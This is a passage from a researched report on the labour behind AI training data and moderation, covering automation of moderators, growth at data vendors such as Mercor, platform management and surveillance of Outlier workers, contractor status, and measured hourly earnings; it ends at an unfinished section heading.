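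It is less clear that the models do the job well. Meta says that in its tests they make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations, but it has not said how many mistakes people make. If people get 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta's employees describe a "mess", in which the software misses nuances, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that break no rule. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which could improve if the system got better in English even while it got worse in Amharic.

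The AI models replacing Meta's human reviewers learned partly from the reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. This fits Gray and Suri's description of the last mile, except that in their account the workers are expected to move on to the next task. Meta may need new decisions when its rules or its users' slang change, but it will need fewer people to make them.

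TikTok also announced in July 2026 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators as part of a move to AI, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that some of the workers TikTok has dismissed are fighting back.

Such layoffs may not all be due to automation. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) found that the platforms cut hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain while turning to AI, but also moved part of the work elsewhere. A moderator in Dublin whose job goes to someone in a cheaper country has not been replaced by a machine, even if her employer gives AI as the reason. A company can also dismiss people before its software is ready, as Meta's staff say Meta did. The layoffs show that employers expect to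 need far fewer moderators, but not exactly how many a safe website requires.

### Whether spending on human data is growing

Some companies that sell human data are thriving, which suggests that AI is not making it unnecessary. The best-documented case is Mercor, which recruits expert trainers. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) reached $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion about five months later and $2 billion in June 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026).

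Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91 per cent of that came from companies that develop AI models. These customers have the best access to AI labels and AI feedback, yet they still pay for human work.

Demand is growing in China too. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million.

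Still, these sales figures cover a few successful companies, not the whole industry, and some of Mercor's growth may have come at the expense of its rivals. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, but it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. Direct costs, which are mostly payments to people, would then fall from 67 to 44 per cent of revenue, and sales would have to grow by about half to keep those costs at the same level in dollars. Mercor's sales have recently been growing much faster than that, so the payments will probably rise for now, though more slowly than sales.

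Developers are also changing what they buy. According to 硅星人, they used to order labels and now order tasks, environments and the programs that check the answers. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026. Some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in certain cases. If they are right, Mercor has bought a technology that could reduce the need for its own contractors. Developers pay annotators for each new label but can reuse a good environment for millions of attempts.

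Buyers are also getting stricter. 硅星人 describes developers who train a model with and without a dataset and compare the results (an ablation). They stop buying datasets that make no difference, and some have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be very poor. Developers evidently buy human data because it currently improves their models, and they would notice if it stopped helping.

Some of the most expensive data comes from people who are not data workers. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for one record of how someone used an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. A contact at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, advised the founder of a profitable app to stop making products and sell such data instead. The founder would be paid, but the users whose clicks make up the records might get nothing, which is close to what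 Ekbia and Nardi predicted.

### Whether the same people keep the work

Gray and Suri expected workers to move on to the next task, but for many workers this is the weakest part of the theory. When Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 annotators in September 2025, it told them it was scaling back general "AI tutors" in favour of specialists in fields such as science and finance. Total demand for human trainers may not have fallen, but general annotators could not become specialists within days. Mechanical Turk's closure in 2026, at a time when Mercor was doubling its sales in four months, also suggests that some workers can lose work while demand grows elsewhere.

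Expert work pays more than general annotation, which suggests that not everyone on the margins of AI earns next to nothing. It exists because general annotators can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one in many of the areas where models still need help. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to correct them, so expertise protects workers only while they can still find the model's mistakes.

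Being in an expert company's network also doesn't mean having work. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network. Even if the company had twice the roughly 30,000 contractors reported for 2026, only about one in 80 people in the network would have a contract.

Training robots has created a new kind of data work that needs no degree. Developers could train chatbots on text that was already online, but the internet has little data on how hands move when they wash a pan. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that a gig-work app better known for supplying cooks to restaurants now pays Americans to wear a camera while they do chores. In a typical set-up, software estimates the position of the hands in each frame, and the model learns to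 predict the next movement from the footage.

The work of recording physical tasks to train robots has spread quickly. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) describes people in India who film themselves in kitchens and factories, and *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that both men and women record domestic jobs. Chinese companies are recruiting on a large scale for the same purpose and use motion sensors as well as head-mounted cameras (Zhou, 2026, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*). Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, has written about how filming her own housework affects her (Dachwitz, 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*).

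Filming chores fits the last-mile paradox, since engineers thought of a new use for AI and found that they needed people for it. It also shows that the industry is not simply moving from unskilled workers to experts. But in five years, companies may no longer pay people to film chores. A company can copy a video of someone folding a shirt as often as it likes, and a robot will learn less from the hundred-thousandth video than from the first. If robots start working in people's homes, they will also produce their own recordings.

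### When the workers use AI themselves

Both sides assume that workers produce the data themselves. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, at EPFL in Switzerland, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. They studied only 44 workers, and people are tempted to use a chatbot for summarising, so the result does not show how common the practice is in other data work. Better models have made the practice easier to carry out and harder to detect. In 2026, 硅星人 passed on unconfirmed reports that experts in the Chinese industry were putting their names to data that models had produced.

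Crowd workers' use of chatbots weakens the case that human labour will remain necessary. If a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer and the requester is satisfied, a machine has already done the task, and the requester could have had the answer for less. In such cases, the number of workers and the amount spent on human data overstate how much human judgement developers are buying.

Annotators who secretly copy answers from AI models are just as much a problem for those who think models can take over the work. If a developer measures a model by how often it agrees with human annotators, and a third of them copied their answers from a similar model, the model will look better than it is. A model trained on copied answers will pick up the other model's mistakes and learn nothing new about what people want. Developers who mix in AI-generated data on purpose can at least label it, check it and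 limit the amount.

The data companies also combine human work with AI. Mercor sells human expertise but is evidently a heavy user of AI. According to TrustList, the company says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. "Salaries" must mean those of its own staff, since contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue and three times that would be double the company's revenue.

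### Permanent, temporary or changing in kind

The evidence best fits the view that the industry's work is changing in kind. But for people who label images or review posts, the work is often temporary. Growth at Mercor doesn't help a moderator dismissed in Dublin, because the new jobs tend to require a medical degree or to be in another country.

No one can show that the need for this labour is permanent. The boom in expert data is only a few years old and depends on a small number of AI developers, who test whether each purchase is worth the money. Mercor expects these developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It is counting on start-ups and large companies in other industries, such as banks, to pay people to test whether AI works in their own businesses. That demand could last a long time, since a bank has reasons to want a person's judgement on a model that handles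 its customers' money. But the forecast comes from a company that was raising money from investors, and it assumes that banks will not trust another model to do the testing.

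## How are the workers hired, checked and dismissed?

Companies that pay a few cents for each human judgement need a cheap way to recruit workers, check their answers and dismiss those who do badly. Crowd-work platforms leave much of this to algorithmic management, software that assigns tasks, measures the work, sets pay or suspends workers. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) also counts the data collection and surveillance behind those decisions as algorithmic management. Outsourcing firms leave more of the hiring, checking and dismissal to supervisors.

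### From sign-up to suspension on a platform

Outlier is a Scale AI platform whose workers write prompts for chatbots, rank the answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as physics and programming. A new worker must supply a phone number, an identity document and tax details before the account shows "ready to task", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. The verification company Persona may also ask for a selfie at sign-up and from time to time afterwards.

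Workers then train alone and without pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives the example of John, from Brighton, who was about to start a PhD in literature when he saw an advert for such work in December 2024. A platform has good reason to test people before giving them a client's work, but if it doesn't pay for their time, it can test far more people than it needs at little cost.

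Workers who pass still have to compete for tasks. Carrer (2026) reports in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that Outlier releases tasks in batches that several people can see at once, and that whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Workers don't know when the next batch will arrive, and they aren't paid for waiting. Carrer draws on interviews that two research groups, DiPLab and Reversing.Works, conducted with 35 Outlier workers in Europe. The workers said they usually had about 20 minutes for a task and that anyone who took longer received half the pay. Clara (not her real name), who worked on Outlier for two years, said she rushed through each task so that others wouldn't take the next one.

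Workers can also be suspended for working too quickly. Lili, an Indonesian mother of four interviewed for Asian Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI*, had two minutes for each task and took just under one. The next morning an email warned her that she had submitted "too fast", and the platform suspended her from the project for a week. Asian Labour Review argues that such rules serve only to control workers' time. A simpler explanation is that very quick answers can be a sign of random clicking or text pasted from a chatbot, although speed alone cannot distinguish cheating from skill.

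Reviewers or software then rate the work, sometimes on criteria the worker has never seen. Another Indonesian trainer, Juli, had to record a conversation with a stranger the platform had paired her with. She received three stars out of five because her voice was too loud. She hadn't known that sound quality counted, and her partner had made the recording. A worker who gets a poor rating can lose future work as well as the payment for that task, because platforms use ratings to decide who gets offered further tasks.

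Some workers get paid for a task only if the client approves it, according to SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). The client can read the answer before deciding, so the worker has already handed over the work when the client rejects it.

A platform can dismiss workers without telling them by no longer offering them tasks, which looks the same to them as a quiet month. On another project, Lili kept to a five-hour limit, and the next day the platform suspended her account because she "had stopped working". She complained to the help desk, which replied that it had lifted the suspension. But no tasks appeared on her dashboard, and she concluded that she had lost the job.

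These accounts come from a few dozen people, some of whom did not name their platform, while Outlier alone has more than 900,000. They show how platforms can treat workers, but not how common that treatment is.

### Test items and majority votes

Requesters usually cannot check each answer, because if they already had all the correct answers they would not need the workers. One solution is to mix in test items with known answers. For example, an expert labels a small set of photographs, and a program hides them among the ordinary ones. The program compares each worker's answers with the expert's and removes anyone who scores below a pass mark.

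Short tests are unreliable. Suppose a worker has to get at least 8 of 10 test items right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time will fail about 7 per cent of the time, and someone who is right only 70 per cent of the time will pass about 38 per cent of the time. With 50 items and a pass mark of 40, those figures fall to about 1 and 8 per cent. The longer test is fairer, but workers have to answer 40 more questions, without pay if the test is part of unpaid training. If an expert sets a wrong answer for a test item, every worker who answers it correctly is marked wrong.

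Another solution is repeated labelling with a majority vote, as on Mechanical Turk. Suppose three workers independently decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a wolf, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The requester gets labels that are 97.2 per cent accurate from workers who are 90 per cent accurate, for three times the labour.

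The same vote can be unfair to an individual worker. A worker who correctly answers "wolf" is outvoted if both of the others are wrong. The probability of this is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if the others are each right 90 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) if they are each right only 70 per cent of the time. In the second case the requester also gets less accurate answers, because the majority is right 86.8 per cent of the time, while the careful worker alone is right 90 per cent of the time.

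Suppose three workers label the same 1,000 photographs and are paid only for answers that match the majority. A careful worker gets 900 right. She loses payment for about 9 of those correct answers if the other two are as careful as she is, and for about 81 if they are right 70 per cent of the time. In the second case, she also goes unpaid for about 49 of her 100 mistakes, but is paid for the other 51 because at least one of the others made the same mistake. More than 60 per cent of her rejected answers are therefore correct.

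Rejections can also count against a worker's rating. Even if she never made a mistake, she would agree with the majority only 91 per cent of the time when working alongside those two colleagues. If the platform suspended everyone below 95 per cent, she would lose her account.

Paying workers for agreement may also make the labels worse. A worker who sees a wolf but expects the others to say "dog" has a reason to say "dog" too. The 97.2 per cent figure assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it doesn't hold if they guess one another's answers or if unclear instructions mislead all three workers. A requester can avoid much of this by using the vote only to choose the label and paying for every answer from workers who pass the test items.

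### An office job at an outsourcing firm

Outsourcing firms assign tasks to the people who label images or moderate posts, so these workers don't have to compete with strangers for each one. A supervisor in the building can answer their questions, but quotas put them under pressure. One former moderator quoted by Brookings read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day, which leaves about 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

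Some platforms also set quotas. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen had to assess 40 an hour, including complicated claims about politics and floods. Some workers used ChatGPT for help.

Job security at outsourcing firms can be weak. According to GIZ, many data workers in Asia and Africa have short-term or "micro" contracts, and many have no written terms at all. Instead of dismissing someone on a one-month contract, a firm can let the contract run out. Workers interviewed for Brookings' study also described forced unpaid overtime and companies that withheld pay. They often have no clear place to complain, since the company that sets the requirements does not employ them.

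ILO researchers found similar problems when they surveyed data workers in India and Kenya. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams connect workers' lower well-being and lack of fair pay to their unequal power relative to the firms and to how little the firms tell them. This was true whether or not the workers had advanced university degrees, so it is hard to blame the conditions on a lack of skill. They write that the engineers who develop the algorithms have more job security and recognition, even though both groups are essential to the product.

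*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found outsourced moderation operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and identified 17 major firms, whose clients are mainly in North America and Europe. The researchers worked with a moderators' union for nine months and received 81 responses to a questionnaire. People who answer a union's questionnaire may be unhappier than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence of where the industry operates than of how a typical moderator feels.

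The most serious claims remain allegations. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that assesses working conditions, notes that workers at firms including Sama and Teleperformance have alleged unfair dismissal and conditions associated with risks of forced labour and human trafficking.

### How clients influence the terms

Clients often have more influence over workers' conditions than their distance from the workers suggests. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, used media reports, union statements and the companies' own publications to identify at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Eighteen of them supply Amazon. These sources are good evidence of who works for whom and what terms firms have published, but weaker evidence of how often firms enforce a particular term, because journalists and unions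 tend to hear about the worst cases.

SOMO found that a single technology company can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue. The intermediary cannot easily refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline from such a client, while the client usually has several other suppliers. Losing the client can also lead to dismissals. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30 per cent of its revenue and cut at least 100 direct employees. No one outside the company knows how many contractors lost work.

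Workers on the Google project had won a pay rise with union support the year before. It is not clear from the timing alone whether the cancellation was a punishment, and Google said it was trying to be more efficient. Either way, workers gain little from an intermediary's concession if the client can leave.

Clients could use their position to improve working conditions. Amazon's cloud business already checks the cybersecurity of the labelling firms it recommends to customers, and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. SOMO found no indication that the company checks how those firms treat their workers. The human rights risks Microsoft has identified in its own AI supply chain include low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. This supports the workers' accounts, since Microsoft had no interest in exaggerating.

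The companies disputed SOMO's account or pointed to improvements. Amazon said it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and gives contributors access to counselling. Scale AI said platforms offer flexible earnings to people who choose when and how much they work.

### Confidentiality agreements

Workers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement before starting a task. Clients have legitimate reasons to ask for one. A worker may see an unreleased product or a stranger's private messages, and if test items leaked, clients could no longer use them to check workers.

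But the agreements can also keep workers from helping one another. Appen's terms forbid them to discuss confidential information in outside "groups or chats", according to Dias. Many workers use such groups to find out how a task works or whether others are also seeing an empty dashboard. Workers who each believe that they alone were unfairly rejected are unlikely to suspect a faulty test item. Those who want to complain may also be unsure what they are allowed to show a journalist or a union.

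Secrecy about clients can also keep workers from knowing what their work is for, so they cannot refuse it on moral grounds. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians to imitate security-camera footage, with no indication of who wanted the videos. She also cites an investigation by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that Appen had supplied a secret US military unit and that African workers had contributed without knowing it.

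### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Two went to the regulator in Austria and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU.

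noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of "invasive tracking". The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026, which allegedly shows connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google and several other companies. The French complaint alleges that one tracking tool logged a worker's cursor movements and keyboard input and contacted its server every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). noyb also objects to the repeated face checks and alleges that Scale AI did not answer four workers who asked for copies of their data.

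Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

Scale AI acknowledges some of the monitoring in its own policies. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, examined an August 2026 notice about projects with screen monitoring. On these projects, Scale AI can capture the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. It normally deletes the images after seven days. If software detects a violation, the worker may be suspended or lose pay, in severe cases because of a single image.

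Workers who refuse the screen monitoring cannot start a paid session on those projects. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, and a worker who needs the money may not feel free to refuse. In its notice, Scale AI avoids this difficulty by relying instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. This seems at odds with the company's public emphasis on consent, although the notice covers only the screen-monitoring tool and not the trackers in noyb's complaints.

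Platforms have good reason to check workers' identities repeatedly to prevent fraud. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. The platforms pay people according to where they live, so someone in a low-wage country can earn more by using a European's account. A client who has paid for a native German speaker may then get someone else, and a single identity check at sign-up would not catch an account that its owner sold a month later. However, the platforms create much of the temptation by paying different rates.

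That argument is much weaker for advertising trackers. Checking a face can reveal that the wrong person is using an account, but it's hard to see how telling LinkedIn which page a worker has open would help. If noyb's technical evidence is accurate, Scale AI will need a different justification for the trackers. A regulator could therefore accept the identity checks and still find the trackers unlawful.

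Other employers and platforms use similar tools. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to record a worker's full screen and use the camera to track their eyes and confirm that they are present. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine employee-monitoring products and found that all nine passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. Much of what noyb objects to may therefore also be common in ordinary offices.

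### What contractor status changes

Platforms generally treat data workers as independent contractors, which affects what the workers can demand at nearly every stage, though the details differ by country.

| Protection | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Usually covers all working time, often including required training | Usually does not apply, so a platform can pay only for accepted tasks |
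| Limits on hours | The employer must usually allow rest and may owe overtime pay | The worker decides when to stop and bears the cost of stopping |
| Sickness and injury | The employer usually pays or contributes to insurance | The worker usually has to arrange cover |
| Dismissal | Most countries require notice, a valid reason or both | The platform can often just stop offering tasks |
| Collective bargaining | A union can negotiate pay | Competition law may forbid workers to agree on prices |
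| Personal data in the EU | The GDPR applies | The GDPR applies |

The last row helps to explain why noyb used data protection law. Its complaints can succeed without a decision on whether Outlier's workers are employees.

Misclassification means treating someone as self-employed when the facts of the work make that person an employee. In many countries a court can disregard what the contract calls the worker and look at who controls the work. A platform that sets the price, times each task, monitors workers' screens and suspends people for working too quickly resembles an employer. But its workers can usually log off when they like, turn down tasks and work for its rivals, which employees often cannot do. Courts in different countries weigh these facts differently, so the same job could be employment in one country and self-employment in another.

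In December 2024 a former worker filed a class action in California alleging that Scale AI had misclassified the people who produce its data, as reported in *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*. Even if workers are classed as employees, there can be a dispute about who employs them. Google and Meta have argued that they do not employ the workers their suppliers hire.

The companies' main argument for contractor status is flexibility. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) describes Scott O'Neil, who sells plumbing supplies in Louisiana and uses his background in web development on Outlier. Someone with a steady job can train a chatbot for an hour in the evening and do no more that week, and few employers offer shifts like that. The arrangement may suit such people better than a part-time job, even without sick pay.

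Flexibility is worth less to people who depend on the money, because they can only choose hours when tasks are available. Some Indonesian trainers check for work when they wake up, in the afternoon and at midnight, sometimes for weeks without finding any. One of them, Reza, worked for 16 hours with hardly a break because the platform hadn't told him how long a project would take. Lili kept working on an assignment while she was in labour with her fourth child, afraid that it would disappear if she stopped.

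## How much do the workers earn, and why?

The rate a platform advertises usually covers only the minutes a worker spends on accepted tasks. Effective hourly pay is the money a worker receives divided by all the time the work takes, including unpaid time spent searching for tasks, training and doing work that is rejected.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker labels 60 images at $0.08 each in 45 minutes. The requester can truthfully advertise $6.40 an hour. But the worker also spent 20 minutes looking for the tasks, and the requester rejects 5 per cent of them, or three images:

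Money received = 57 × $0.08 = $4.56

Time spent = 45 + 20 = 65 minutes

Effective hourly pay = $4.56 × 60/65 ≈ $4.21

The worker earns about a third less than the advertised rate. Most of the loss comes from time spent searching for tasks. Even with no rejections, the worker would make only $4.43 an hour. Researchers differ in how much of this unpaid time they count, so two studies can report different pay for the same work.

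### Logs from Mechanical Turk

The most detailed measurements come from Mechanical Turk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses logs from a browser extension that recorded when workers accepted, submitted or gave up a task. The logs cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers measured working time. Only about 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

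The lower figure comes from adding up the time between accepting and submitting each task. This counts some minutes twice, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others taking them. Counting overlapping tasks as one stretch of work gives $2.11, and adding gaps of up to a minute between tasks gives $1.99.

Rejections cost workers very little. The extension recorded the outcome of less than a third of tasks, and requesters rejected 0.6 per cent of those. Workers lost far more time on tasks they gave up, which paid nothing and made up about 13 per cent of tasks but almost a third of the recorded hours. That share of hours may be too high. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the average more than six minutes, so a few very long ones account for much of the total, and some workers may have forgotten about them. But workers also had a reason to give up a doubtful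 task, since a rejection could shut them out of later work.

The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, several times what the typical worker made. The average is higher because it counts every requester once, whether they posted one task or 405,709, and some of the biggest requesters paid very little. Median pay was $1.13 an hour for copying out text from images and $10.30 for judging videos, so workers who found the better-paid tasks could do quite well.

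The workers in the study had chosen to install a tool that shows hourly pay, and half had about six hours of recorded work or less. Beginners are slower, so the median may understate what regular workers made, though probably not by much. Total earnings divided by total time, with overlapping tasks counted once, come to about $2.60 an hour, and that figure mostly reflects the heaviest users. A bigger problem is that the logs do not record where people lived. Two dollars buys much more in Chennai than in Ohio, so the federal minimum wage is the wrong comparison for some of the sample.

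People still use these data to describe the industry, although they are about ten years old and Mechanical Turk has now closed. US legislators cited the $1.77 figure in a letter about data workers, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

### Earnings in India, Kenya and other developing countries

The other often-repeated figure is "about US$2 per hour" for workers in developing countries. Rani and Dhir call it the median, but this appears to be a mistake. In their brief with Gobel, which uses the ILO's 2017 survey of microtask platforms, $2.10 is the mean and $1.20 is the median. A minority of high earners pulled up the mean, while half the workers earned $1.20 an hour or less.

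Rani and colleagues also report surveys from 2022 that include outsourcing firms, for which systematic pay data are scarce:

| Workers surveyed in 2022 | Mean hourly earnings | Median hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| India, microtask platforms | $3.70 | $1.70 |
| India, outsourcing firms | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Kenya, microtask platforms | $1.10 | $0.80 |
| Kenya, outsourcing firms | $1.10 | $1.10 |

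Rani and colleagues had expected outsourcing firms to pay more than platforms, and were surprised to find that mean earnings there were similar or lower. Median earnings, however, were higher at outsourcing firms in both countries. Platforms offer a chance of much higher pay, but most people on them don't get it. Within Indian outsourcing firms, content moderators earned a median of $2.00 an hour, less than the $2.40 for annotators, even though moderation is the more disturbing work.

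Whether these wages are low by local standards depends on the comparison. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour around that time, according to Perrigo's (2023) investigation for Time, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The typical outsourced data worker in the ILO survey earned over a quarter less than that. India's minimum wages vary by state and skill. The national floor of 178 rupees a day was worth less than 30 US cents an hour in 2022, so data workers there made several times as much. But the floor is meant for unskilled labourers, and many data workers have degrees. The earnings of other graduates of the same age would be a more useful comparison, but Rani and colleagues do not report them. They also do not give the number of people surveyed or explain whether the hours include unpaid time.

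### The 2025 survey of American workers

American data workers earn much more, though still not much by American standards. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA (a branch of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union) and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour among the 137 people whose wages they used.

That is twice the federal minimum wage but less than two-thirds of the median for all US workers, which was about $24 in 2024. The typical respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. This is above the 2025 federal poverty line for someone living alone ($15,650) but below the line for a family of three ($26,650). A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

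Many states have higher minimum wages than the federal one, and some vendors pay barely more than the state minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the minimum there was $13.75. He expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15.

The $15 median does not account for unpaid waiting. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week receives $435. Three additional unpaid hours reduce the effective rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Both rates would have been below Missouri's minimum. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

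Time limits can reduce pay further. One Telus worker had five minutes to check a video for rule-breaking, however long the video was. If the check took ten minutes, Telus still paid for five, which would cut a $14 hourly rate to $7.

The median wage was $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees, but only 21 contractors reported a wage. Of the contractors, 56 per cent said they were not paid for training, compared with 25 per cent of employees. American contractors also have to pay the employer's share of payroll taxes.

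The organisers tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. TechEquity and AWU-CWA introduced their questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, by saying that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". As with the union questionnaire for African moderators, unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said the results showed that poor conditions were "widespread" in American data work. A self-selected sample can't show that, even with more responses gathered in the same way.

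Still, employees generally know their hourly rate, and the $15 median fits other evidence on the pay of Google's raters, who made up much of the sample. In 2023 they won a rise to $14, from as little as $10, and a promise of $15. Google already had a $15 minimum for contract staff, but the raters did not qualify because their hours were capped, according to OnLabor (2024). The survey is therefore better evidence of what Google's suppliers pay than of what American data workers earn in general.

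### AI trainers and experts

John, the literature student in Brighton who trained chatbots for Outlier, started on $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his pay to $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed put their effective hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individuals' rough estimates that nobody checked against logs, but they are in line with other evidence on unpaid time. In a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, which AlgorithmWatch cites, people worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. With that share of unpaid time, $15 an hour becomes a little under $10.

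Doctors, lawyers and programmers who train models can earn far higher rates. Mercor said in 2025 that its contractors averaged about $85 an hour. But a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. If Mercor passed on two-thirds of the $614 million it earned in the first half of 2026 to 30,000 contractors, they received an average of about $2,300 a month each, equivalent to 27 hours of work at $85 an hour. This average is rough because Mercor had somewhat more than 30,000 contractors, and some of them surely worked full time while others did almost nothing.

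An advanced degree does not guarantee an expert's rate. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited people with doctorates for their knowledge, but they ended up doing the same tasks as everyone else.

### Claims of wage theft

Several former workers have accused Scale AI in court of wage theft, which means keeping money that a worker is legally owed. Steve McKinney, who brought the misclassification suit of December 2024, alleges that the company promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. In another California suit, filed in January 2025, an annotator alleges that Scale AI knowingly failed to pay for overtime and rest periods.

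The legal strength of such claims depends on what the worker was not paid for. Unpaid training may be lawful if the worker is a genuine contractor, so claims about it often depend on whether the worker was classified correctly. Withholding payment for finished work is harder to defend, because even a contractor is owed the agreed price. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy and did not pay the roughly $20 to $30 they had earned. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft. One of the American respondents described a colleague who had almost $1,000 in a suspended account and regained access to it two years later.

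### Competition for tasks

Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can label a photograph, so people in rich countries compete for the job with people who have few other ways to earn $2 an hour. The requester only needs to offer enough to attract the workers the job requires. Rani and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" caused by a surplus of cheap labour. In their surveys, well-educated people took repetitive work largely because they could not find better jobs nearby. Their education gave them little advantage, since workers considered attention to small details the most important skill.

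Competition can reduce effective pay even if the price per task stays the same. An Outlier worker in Portugal said tasks had become very scarce as more people joined. If the worker in the invented example has to search for an hour instead of 20 minutes, effective pay falls from $4.21 to $2.61, although the requester still pays $0.08 per image.

Clients have less choice when they need people from a particular country. Someone in Nairobi could not easily judge whether a search result is useful to a person in Missouri, which helps explain why American raters earn so much more than Kenyan annotators.

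### Subcontracting and the OpenAI–Sama contract

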